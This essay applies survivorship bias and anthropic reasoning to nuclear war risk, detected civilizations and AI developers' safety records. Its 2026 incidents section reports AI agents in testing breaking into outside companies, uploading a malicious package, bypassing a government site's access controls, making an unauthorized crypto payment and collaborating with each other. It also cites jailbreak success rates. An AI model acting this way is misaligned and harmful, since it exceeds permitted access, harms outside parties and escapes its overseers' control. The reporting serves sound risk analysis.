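The inhabitants' world had a 95% chance of surviving if the attacks were weak and a 3% chance if they were strong, so the inhabitants should be 97% confident that the attacks are weak. The stranger should stay at 50%, because there would have been surviving worlds to bring her to in either case, about 951 if the attacks were weak and about 31 if they were strong.

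Once the inhabitants learn about the other worlds and how the stranger's destination was chosen, they should no longer be confident that the attacks are weak. She had about a 1 in 951 chance of coming to their world if the attacks are weak, but a 1 in 31 chance if they are strong. Her arrival is evidence for strong attacks that cancels the evidence for weak attacks from their survival, so they should now agree with her on 50%.

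Believers in the anthropic shadow think of everyone as a stranger like this, sent to whichever planet happened to survive. But people are products of their own planet and would not have turned up on another one if Earth had been destroyed, so they are more like the inhabitants before the stranger arrives.

As with the mines, the stranger has this problem only if the worlds share one danger. She then needs to find out how many of the 1,000 worlds are still there. If each world faces its own danger, she can learn as much from her new world's survival as its inhabitants do.

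## The survival record of humanity and of other civilizations

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a record of 81 years. People know this record as inhabitants of the world that survived, not as outsiders who were brought to it afterwards, so they can treat it much as the journalist treated the record of the fund she had named in advance.

### What 81 years can show

After 81 years without nuclear war, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7%, on the yearly risk. Laplace's rule of succession, the formula behind the 6/7 chance for a developer's next product, gives a single estimate instead. After n years without a disaster, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2), which here is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

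Laplace's rule assumes that every yearly risk from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the start. That implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, so anyone who started with a lower estimate should usually end up below 1.2%.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 clean years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but it can hardly distinguish 0.5% from 0.1%.

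The record since 1945 also contains less exposure to nuclear risk than its 81 years suggest. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, so for the first four years no country could have answered an American nuclear attack in kind. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. If there were five, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of nuclear use in such a crisis is 45%.

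### Estimates built from steps

Researchers can learn more from the record by splitting the path to nuclear war into steps, some of which have happened. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes such a calculation by Martin Hellman. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, and one of them did, which gives a rate of about one such crisis every 50 years. He guessed the other two probabilities, using 10% to 50% for the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon and the same range for the chance that this escalates to full-scale war. Multiplying the crisis rate by both probabilities gives a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5%.

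*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can lead to a disaster. In the American warning system, a sign of attack from one set of sensors leads to a "missile display conference". If a second kind of sensor confirms it, officers hold a "threat assessment conference". If they have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a "missile attack conference", at which the president decides whether to launch.

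Barrett and colleagues gave each step a range of possible values and ran 10,000 simulations. The average risk was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

The last step is the weakest part of the model. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm, in 1995, that had led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of a launch the next time, after one such alarm without a launch. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that methods like this are better at giving a range than a best estimate. Some of the model's inputs are probably too high, but it also leaves out many ways the system could fail.

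They checked their result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, assuming that the warning systems had stayed much the same over that period. Those years are consistent with a risk of up to 8%, and their average is well below that. Extending the same check to 2026 lowers the limit to about 6%, which is below the top of their range.

Baum and colleagues later listed 14 ways for a nuclear war to start and 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They gave no probability because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about this.

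More recently, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 specialists and 41 people with strong forecasting records on how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5%, according to an abstract from Harvard's Belfer Center. Spread evenly over 21 years, that is about 0.24% a year.

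| Event | Method | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear war | Rule of three | At most 3.7% |
| Any nuclear war | Laplace's rule | 1.2% |
| Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | Multiplying four steps | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| American or Russian launch on a false alarm | Fault tree | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | Survey of specialists | 0.24% |

Some of these estimates conflict. A launch on a false alarm would probably kill more than 10 million people, yet the fault tree's median for this one cause, 0.9% a year, is almost four times the specialists' figure of 0.24% for all causes. The clean record can't settle which is right, since 81 clean years are only 1.7 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher.

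Individual forecasters disagree far more. In March 2022, eight people with excellent forecasting records estimated a Londoner's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon within a month. The Carnegie Endowment reports answers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, so the highest was 4 million times the lowest. Forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with what happens, but there have been too few nuclear attacks or near misses for them to do so.

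### Close calls

In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* quotes a declassified report that concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. An explosion would have been an accident rather than a war, though someone could have mistaken it for an attack.

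During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Baum and colleagues cite two versions of what happened on board. In one, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing.

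The 1995 alarm began when Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached Russia's leaders, who decided not to launch. A Soviet satellite also falsely reported an attack in 1983, but Barrett and colleagues put that incident one level lower because it never got as far as a decision on whether to launch.

Baum and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close. Either side can cite the same near misses as evidence, so the question is how well each safeguard has been tested.

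In the yearly figures used by Barrett and colleagues, American false alarms led to a total of 999 missile display conferences and six threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983. No false alarm is known to have led to a missile attack conference in the United States. The missile display conferences therefore stopped more than 99% of alarms, which is good evidence that this first check works. But the threat assessment conferences, the second check, faced only six alarms, and stopping all six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

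Most of those alarms also came in calm periods, and the checks become weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who explained that the American warning center gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Signs of attack from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could count as one, so a single faulty sensor might supply the other. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, a 30-day crisis would include about 12 first-level alarms. Tertrais may be right about how the system performs in peacetime, but the record doesn't justify the same confidence about a crisis.

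### How long the peace must last

Large wars of any kind have also been less common since 1945, a pattern known as the "long peace". *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested whether chance could explain this, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter by battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years on average.

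Clauset simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes stays the same over time. He kept the real starting dates of the wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from all the real sizes. Of these histories, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

This test accounts for people having picked out the long peace in hindsight, because it looks for a peaceful period anywhere in the simulated history. If someone had chosen the years 1940 to 2003 in advance, the chance of five or fewer large wars in those years, at the same overall rate, would be only about 15%.

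If the postwar pattern continues, it will take about 100 more years to become statistically unusual. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would become unusual only a few decades sooner. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model that included details such as who fought and why might shorten it. His data end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which led to a war well above his threshold for a large war.

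A real change could still have happened after 1945. Clauset concludes only that it can't have been dramatic. If nothing has changed, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

### What leaders can claim

Suppose a sound nuclear policy has a 0.1% risk of nuclear war each year and a reckless one has a 1% risk. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are about 2.1 times as likely under the sound policy. A president's eight years without nuclear war are much weaker evidence of a sound policy, because they are only 1.08 times as likely under it. Nearly every president who looks back on a term in office can also say that no nuclear war occurred.

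The peaceful end of a crisis is also weak evidence that leaders chose a safe plan. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a history of the Cuban missile crisis in which the "hawks" favored whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, and the "doves" wanted the lowest risk of nuclear war. If one plan had a 5% chance of ending in war and another had a 30% chance, a peaceful ending would be only 1.4 times as likely under the safer plan. Someone who began with even odds about which plan the president had chosen would end up 58% confident that it was the safer one.

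Sometimes the danger never arises, so the estimate of its risk is never tested. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in the fall of 2022, American intelligence saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew from the city that November, before any encirclement, so Putin's not using a nuclear weapon there is almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

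It is also hard to tell which policy prevented war. Baum and colleagues explain that keeping missiles on high alert is supposed to deter an attack but makes an accidental launch more likely. A clean record depends on both risks together, and on what the other side did, so it can't show whether high alert made war more or less likely. Leaders who want to defend the policy need evidence about each risk separately, such as how often false alarms occur and how long officers have to check them.

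### The claim that survival tells us nothing

Some people go further and claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about its risks, because we wouldn't be here if it had gone badly. Baum and colleagues make a weaker claim, citing the anthropic shadow as one of several reasons to think the risk of nuclear war is higher than its past frequency suggests.

The historical record is far from worthless as evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would probably have left many people alive to record them. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a war that would have killed a quarter of humanity. Even if we use the formula from Ćirković and colleagues, and replace the chance of survival with the share of people who survive, survivors would underestimate the risk by a factor of only 1.17.

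For wars that nobody would have survived, the claim fails for the reasons Thomas gave. Suppose a woman who was 20 in 1949 thought the yearly risk of such a war was equally likely to be 1% or 5%. By the time the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, she had seen 42 years without one, which is 5.7 times as likely if the risk was 1%. She should then have been 85% confident that it was 1%. Her granddaughter, born in 2000, should draw the same conclusion from the same history.

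The granddaughter should be more careful about the future. The Cold War was mainly a contest between two nuclear powers, so its record is weaker evidence about a world in which more countries have nuclear weapons.

### Civilizations seen from outside

Astronomers searching for other civilizations would be in the stranger's position. They look for technosignatures, detectable signs of technology such as radio signals, so they can find only civilizations that have left some.

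*Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) argues that the first civilization we detect will probably be older than ours. It compares the search to a walk through an old forest. Trees that live more than 1,000 years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow there but 10% of those standing on a given day, because each one stands so long.

In their model, every civilization has the same constant chance of ending each year, so lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with some mean τ. If the chance of detection is proportional to lifetime L, the lifetimes of detected civilizations have the density

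(L/τ²) × e^(−L/τ)

The mean of this distribution is 2τ, so detected civilizations last twice as long on average as civilizations in general. In one version of the model, the oldest 1% make up about 4% of first contacts.

All civilizations in this model face the same hazard rate, so the old ones have been lucky and have not made safer choices than the others. If civilizations differ in how safe they are, an old one is more likely to be a safe one, but its survival is still a poor guide to a new civilization's chances. Suppose 90% of civilizations last 1,000 years and 10% last 100,000 years. At any moment, about 92% of those in existence are the long-lived kind, but a new civilization has only a 10% chance of being one.

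In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light-years of Earth, with durations of up to a billion years. Nearly all the detectable ones lasted at least a million years. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a technosignature that lasts 1,000 years has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of being visible now, compared with 1 in 10 for one that lasts a billion years.

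But signs of a civilization can outlast it. The Voyager space probes could outlive humanity by millions of years, and Balbi and Ćirković think that many detectable technosignatures may come from extinct civilizations. Finding one would then be no evidence that its makers had managed their risks well. Kipping and colleagues consider only civilizations that still exist.

The bias toward long-lived signals also depends on how common short-lived ones are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) considers a case where the frequency of signals of duration L is proportional to 1/L³, with a minimum of one year. Detection still favors long signals, but they are so rare that a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years.

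Brightness may matter even more than age. The distance at which we can see a source grows with the square root of its power output, so the volume in which we can see it grows as the output raised to the power 3/2. A civilization that gives off 100 times as much power is visible throughout 1,000 times the volume. Suppose 1,000 civilizations grow cautiously and another 1,000 expand so recklessly that 900 of them destroy themselves, while the 100 survivors become 100 times as bright as the cautious civilizations. About 99% of the civilizations we could detect would then be reckless.

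A civilization might also be brightest while it is destroying itself. Kipping (2025) suggests in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* that the first one we detect may be unusually "loud" and in a brief, unstable or even final phase. Early detections in astronomy have been unrepresentative before. Of the 22 planets confirmed around other stars before 2000, seven were giants orbiting very close to their star, yet fewer than 1% of Sun-like stars have such a planet. Kipping calculates that if every civilization is loud for a millionth of its lifetime and releases more than 1% of its lifetime energy in that phase, loud civilizations will dominate detections.

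Selection by age favors long-lived civilizations, while selection by brightness may favor some that are about to end. Until astronomers know which effect is stronger, they could learn little from a single detection about how dangerous a civilization's choices were.

### Human societies known from their remains

Unlike a sample of surviving funds, the historical record includes many societies that failed. The Inca and Roman empires, for example, are famous even though both collapsed. The record may still be missing societies that left few traces, whether or not they lasted.

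Durable remains don't reliably show that a society lasted long. Balbi and Ćirković note that a long-lived civilization built the Egyptian pyramids, while a relatively short-lived one built the walls of Cuzco. Artifacts are less likely to survive on floodplains, in earthquake zones, or on coasts that the sea has covered since the last ice age. A society might therefore be missing from the record because of where it lived, however well it managed its risks.

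Kipping and colleagues mention a list of past civilizations whose lifetimes average 336 years, and they warn that the sample is neither representative nor unbiased. If a society's chance of being listed were proportional to how long it lasted, the true average would be about half as long, as in their model of detectable civilizations. The bias is probably weaker than that, because such a strong bias would make very short lifetimes rare on the list, and the listed lifetimes roughly fit an exponential distribution, in which short ones are the most common.

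Anyone who uses a list of past civilizations to judge which policies are safe has to decide what counts as a disaster. Many people lived on after their empire fell, so the civilizations' average lifetime of 336 years is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. If large societies that built in stone are more likely to be on the list, conclusions from comparing their policies may not apply to smaller societies that left little behind.

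## What the record of fast-moving AI developers shows

The AI industry is so young that its best-known failures are easy to look up. Its leading companies release new systems every few months, and none of these systems has caused a global catastrophe. How strongly this record supports the companies' methods depends partly on why we see these companies and not others.

### What selected the leading developers

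Survivorship bias of the kind Wald corrected for would require accidents to have removed many AI developers, and there is little sign that they have. By 2024 competing had become extremely expensive, and two well-funded start-ups, Inflection and Adept, dropped out that year when Microsoft and Amazon hired their leaders and many of their staff. Accidents have ended products more often than companies. Microsoft and Meta both still develop AI, although Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it posted racist messages, and Meta took down a demo of its science model Galactica after three days in 2022.

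In October 2023, a self-driving taxi made by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, its majority owner, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. Anyone who judges driverless cars by Waymo's record should therefore count Cruise's as well.

These are well-known cases rather than a full count, and a small firm could have closed after an accident without attracting attention. But if companies usually drop out because they run out of money, their absence does little to distort the accident record. A developer that ran out of money after four years without an accident still adds four accident-free years to the record, provided that its money troubles were unrelated to its safety.

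Commercial selection can favor risky methods even when nobody has had an accident. If 100 careful developers and 100 hasty ones start out, and 10 of the careful ones become leaders while speed helps 30 of the hasty ones do so, then three quarters of the leaders are hasty. Commercial success would then be evidence of haste, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would cause a catastrophe, write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that we can't count on the most reckless companies being too incompetent to matter, because cutting corners is often competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system before two crashes killed 346 people, yet both companies are still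 giants.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose two companies that had survived, so their examples show that companies that cut corners don't always fail, but not how often they succeed.

A test by the nonprofit SaferAI, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, gives more direct evidence. GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Refusals are only one kind of safeguard, but a model can evidently lack them and still be nearly as capable as the leading models.

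### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. The page listed 19 cases by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it.

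McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and at the end of July it reported three break-ins. The search had missed some runs, and a fourth incident, from January, turned up in August.

Anthropic describes all four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). They happened during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured and the connection was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional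 target.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite plenty of evidence against it, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehavior this severe in its audits before release. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, it found no other case as bad.

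Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. Google confirmed similar cases in September, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

### Why the counts can't rank the companies

A satirical website, Felony Bench, counts the cases in which a developer's AI agents affected outsiders. In August 2026 it listed eight each for Anthropic and OpenAI, one for Meta and none for Google. Google's count rose from zero the next month, when the company confirmed its cases.

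The number of known incidents depends on three things:

known incidents = actual incidents × share found × share published

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, finds 80% of them and publishes every one it finds. Another has 40, finds 10% and publishes half of those. The public will know of eight incidents at the first developer and two at the second, although the second actually had four times as many.

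Testing can also cause incidents. Four of Anthropic's eight incidents came from an exercise by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. A developer that allowed no such tests would have avoided these four incidents without making its models any safer.

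New reporting rules can also raise the number of reported incidents. In September, OpenAI published six cases as the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported AI incidents across the industry in 2025. People were also using AI far more, so the total can't show whether each use became more dangerous.

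Anthropic similarly wrote that people should be cautious about drawing conclusions from its first three incidents because they were not a controlled comparison. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the passage.

Even a correct count of incidents can mislead if the danger seldom arose. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000, but perhaps only a few of those runs combined a hacking task with a real connection and no solution inside the exercise. When Anthropic simulated that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In terms of the near-miss model, dangerous events were rare, but Mythos 5 handled them badly. Two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well simulated results carry over to the real world.

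### Failures that surface months later

Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, but Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. An observer at the end of June would therefore have seen a much cleaner record than OpenAI had. Later reports can also change what people know about an incident. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that new details about the attack on Hugging Face emerged in August, including that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating.

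In a simple model of such delays, a hidden incident has a 20% chance of becoming known each month. An incident from the latest month then has a 20% chance of being known by now, one from the month before has a 36% chance, and one from the month before that has a 49% chance. These chances add up to about one, so three months without a known incident provide only about as much evidence as one month would if every incident became known immediately. Twelve such months provide about as much as eight.

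The discount is largest for the newest systems, which are usually the ones people most want to judge. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). By mid-October OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6 Astra, and by November 17 the testing company Gray Swan had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 was the flagship for about three months, so a clean record over that time would have counted as about one month.

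### A record from weaker systems

Earlier models' records are some evidence about the next model. But a chatbot from 2022 couldn't have broken into several companies unaided, so its failure to do so is no more evidence of safety than the return of a bomber that nobody shot at. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks for them. The record of exposure to that danger starts only with models this capable.

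New models can also be safer than old ones, as the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's replication suggests. An old record may therefore overstate the risk of new models as well as understate it.

Companies change their policies too. The reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this happened before governments had created a durable alternative. A company's record under a stricter policy is weaker evidence of how it will behave now.

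### Catastrophes that would strike everyone

When one of the ten imaginary mining companies had a disaster, an observer could learn something about the other nine. A global AI catastrophe could wipe out all the developers at once, along with anyone who might have compared them, so there would never be a time when some developers had failed in this way and others had not.

Suppose that for four years each of ten developers has been able to cause such a catastrophe, that all ten run the same risk, and that none has caused one. Those 40 developer-years are fair evidence, because Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow applies here too. The 95% upper bound on annual risk is 7.2% for each developer, but 53% for the risk that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe.

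The record is even less useful for comparing developers. If one developer has a 5% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance, both will have clean records for as long as the world survives. Four clean years are only 1.2 times as likely for the safer one. Competition can't weed out the dangerous developers either, because a global catastrophe would remove the careful ones too.

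### What the safety ratings measure

Since accident records are so short, some organizations rate developers' precautions instead. For the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. These are their grades:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
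| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The companies with the top three grades also make some of the most capable models, which is evidence against the idea that only the least careful companies succeed. But large companies can afford more safety staff and paperwork.

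The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. So the ratings, like the incident counts, partly measure how much companies disclose.

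eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. The evidence also stops at June 3, before the disclosures of the summer.

Ratings of models are more recent. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of whether attackers can trick a model into helping with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 13% of the time against Astra and 44% of the time against Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer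 scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time.

These tests are better than incident counts for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions. But they mostly cover requests a model should refuse. Mythos 5 caused harm while carrying out a task its testers had given it, so a refusal test might not have revealed the problem.

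### The argument from past false alarms

Some prominent people in technology argue that earlier alarms about new technology were wrong, so the alarm about AI probably is too. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen compared fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus and pointed out that fire, despite its dangers, became a foundation of civilization. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued similarly in a public debate that year. He said that Socrates had worried writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had thought train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometers an hour.

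The argument is roughly that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. But Andreessen and LeCun chose fire, writing, printing and trains as examples because the fears about them proved exaggerated. LeCun also mentioned the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old predictions of doom that failed. A correct warning couldn't appear in such a collection. For example, the physician Alice Hamilton warned in 1925 that lead in gasoline would poison the public, and the United States didn't fully ban it for cars until 1996. Adding AI to a list of technologies that turned out well assumes that its dangers are overestimated, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

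Even if most warnings are false, a warning can be a reason for concern. Suppose 20 of 100 new technologies are very dangerous, and experts warn about 18 of those and 36 of the 80 safe ones. Two thirds of the warnings are false, but a technology that experts warn about has a 33% chance of being very dangerous, compared with 20% for new technologies in general.

A better version of the argument relies on trial and error rather than a list of false alarms. Many technologies were dangerous at first, and people made them safer by trying them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Engines used to set vehicles on fire, so engineers added firewalls and fire suppression. Someone who picked a hundred inventions in advance might well find that most became acceptably safe this way, or that people gave up the ones that didn't. This is a good reason for optimism about dangers that leave people able to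 try again. People could recover from the failure of airships because airplanes could replace them and those who hadn't been aboard could learn from the crashes.

In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This record is evidence of safety, especially for harms that would show up quickly. If a billion conversations passed without a particular harm that someone would have noticed, the rule of three would put its rate below about 3 per billion.

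However, the past four years have included reports of harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. Courts will have to decide those claims.

Four years without a global catastrophe are stronger evidence against some predictions than others. Someone who thought widely used chatbots had a 30% chance of causing one each year should have given four years without one only a 24% chance, so the record counts against that view. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the catastrophe to come from systems much more capable than today's. They and the optimists would both have predicted no catastrophe in these four years, so the likelihood ratio between their views is about 1. Supporters of either view need other evidence, such as how well developers can understand and control the systems they already have.

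### Learning through gradual release

Many developers say they make AI safer by releasing it gradually. In the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that developers can't foresee every problem, so they should release weaker systems first and learn from what happens, instead of having only one chance to get a very powerful system right. He said gradual release also gives governments and the public time to adapt.

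Fixing problems after release sometimes works as intended. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively, a fault OpenAI had not found in testing before release. Developers can also release models in stages. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners so that its capabilities could be assessed before its public release.

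Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers learn enough from such failures. *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI with the Apollo program. A fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the ground in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't trace faults this way. Developers instead retrain the model until the bad behavior becomes rare, and excessive flattery was still a problem in August 2025.

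Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents suggests that developers can learn something from a failure without fully explaining it. Its researchers could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but they found that more alignment training reduced it, and they added tests based on the incidents. However, harmful behavior occurred in 30% of simulated runs, which falls well short of the safety expected of an airliner.

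Releasing a model slowly to the public also doesn't limit what it can do while its developer is testing it. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests of the kind it runs before release, and many of OpenAI's agents were still inside the company.

Gradual release also works only if developers notice a failure before they take the next step. The model that made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26 belonged to the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later and discovered the payment in September.

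## How far to discount a successful competitor's record

Suppose one AI developer releases powerful models faster than its rivals and has never had a major accident. Other developers have to decide whether to copy it, and regulators may face pressure to relax rules that it seems not to need. Both should give its clean record some weight, and the procedure below helps work out how much.

### The procedure

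1. Define the disaster and the exposure before looking at the record. For AI, the exposure should include a developer's own tests and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.
2. List everyone who began with the same strategy, including companies that closed, sold themselves or changed course.
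3. State how this actor came to notice. Somebody may have named it in advance, or picked it afterwards because it was winning.
4. Judge commonality. As Stambaugh showed with funds, the failure of other actors should lower the estimate for a survivor only if they shared some of its risk.
5. Count only comparable exposure, meaning periods when the actor's systems, methods and surroundings were like today's.
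6. Add near misses, and estimate how likely each one was to become a disaster.
7. Inspect the strategy itself, because results alone may not reveal a hidden risk, as Foster and Young showed with fund managers.

### A rival with four clean years

Suppose the rival has gone four years without a major accident, meaning one in which its AI kills people or does at least $1 billion of damage. Its annual chance of such an accident is either 2% or 15%, and the two are equally likely before we consider its record. The chance of four years without an accident is 92% at the lower rate and 52% at the higher one. The record is therefore 1.8 times as likely at the lower rate, which raises the probability that the rate is 2% from 50% to 64%.

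An observer who gives a rival even odds of being careful should check that those odds are right for a market leader, since she noticed the rival because it leads the market. If she meant the odds for developers in general, and hasty developers are three times as likely as careful ones to become leaders, she should start with a 25% chance that this rival is careful. Four clean years then raise that chance to only 37%. If she already had leaders in mind when she chose even odds, adjusting them for the rival's market lead would count the same fact twice.

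Next, she checks in which of those years the rival could have caused such an accident. If it spent three of them selling chatbots that couldn't have, only the latest year counts, and the 64% falls to 54%.

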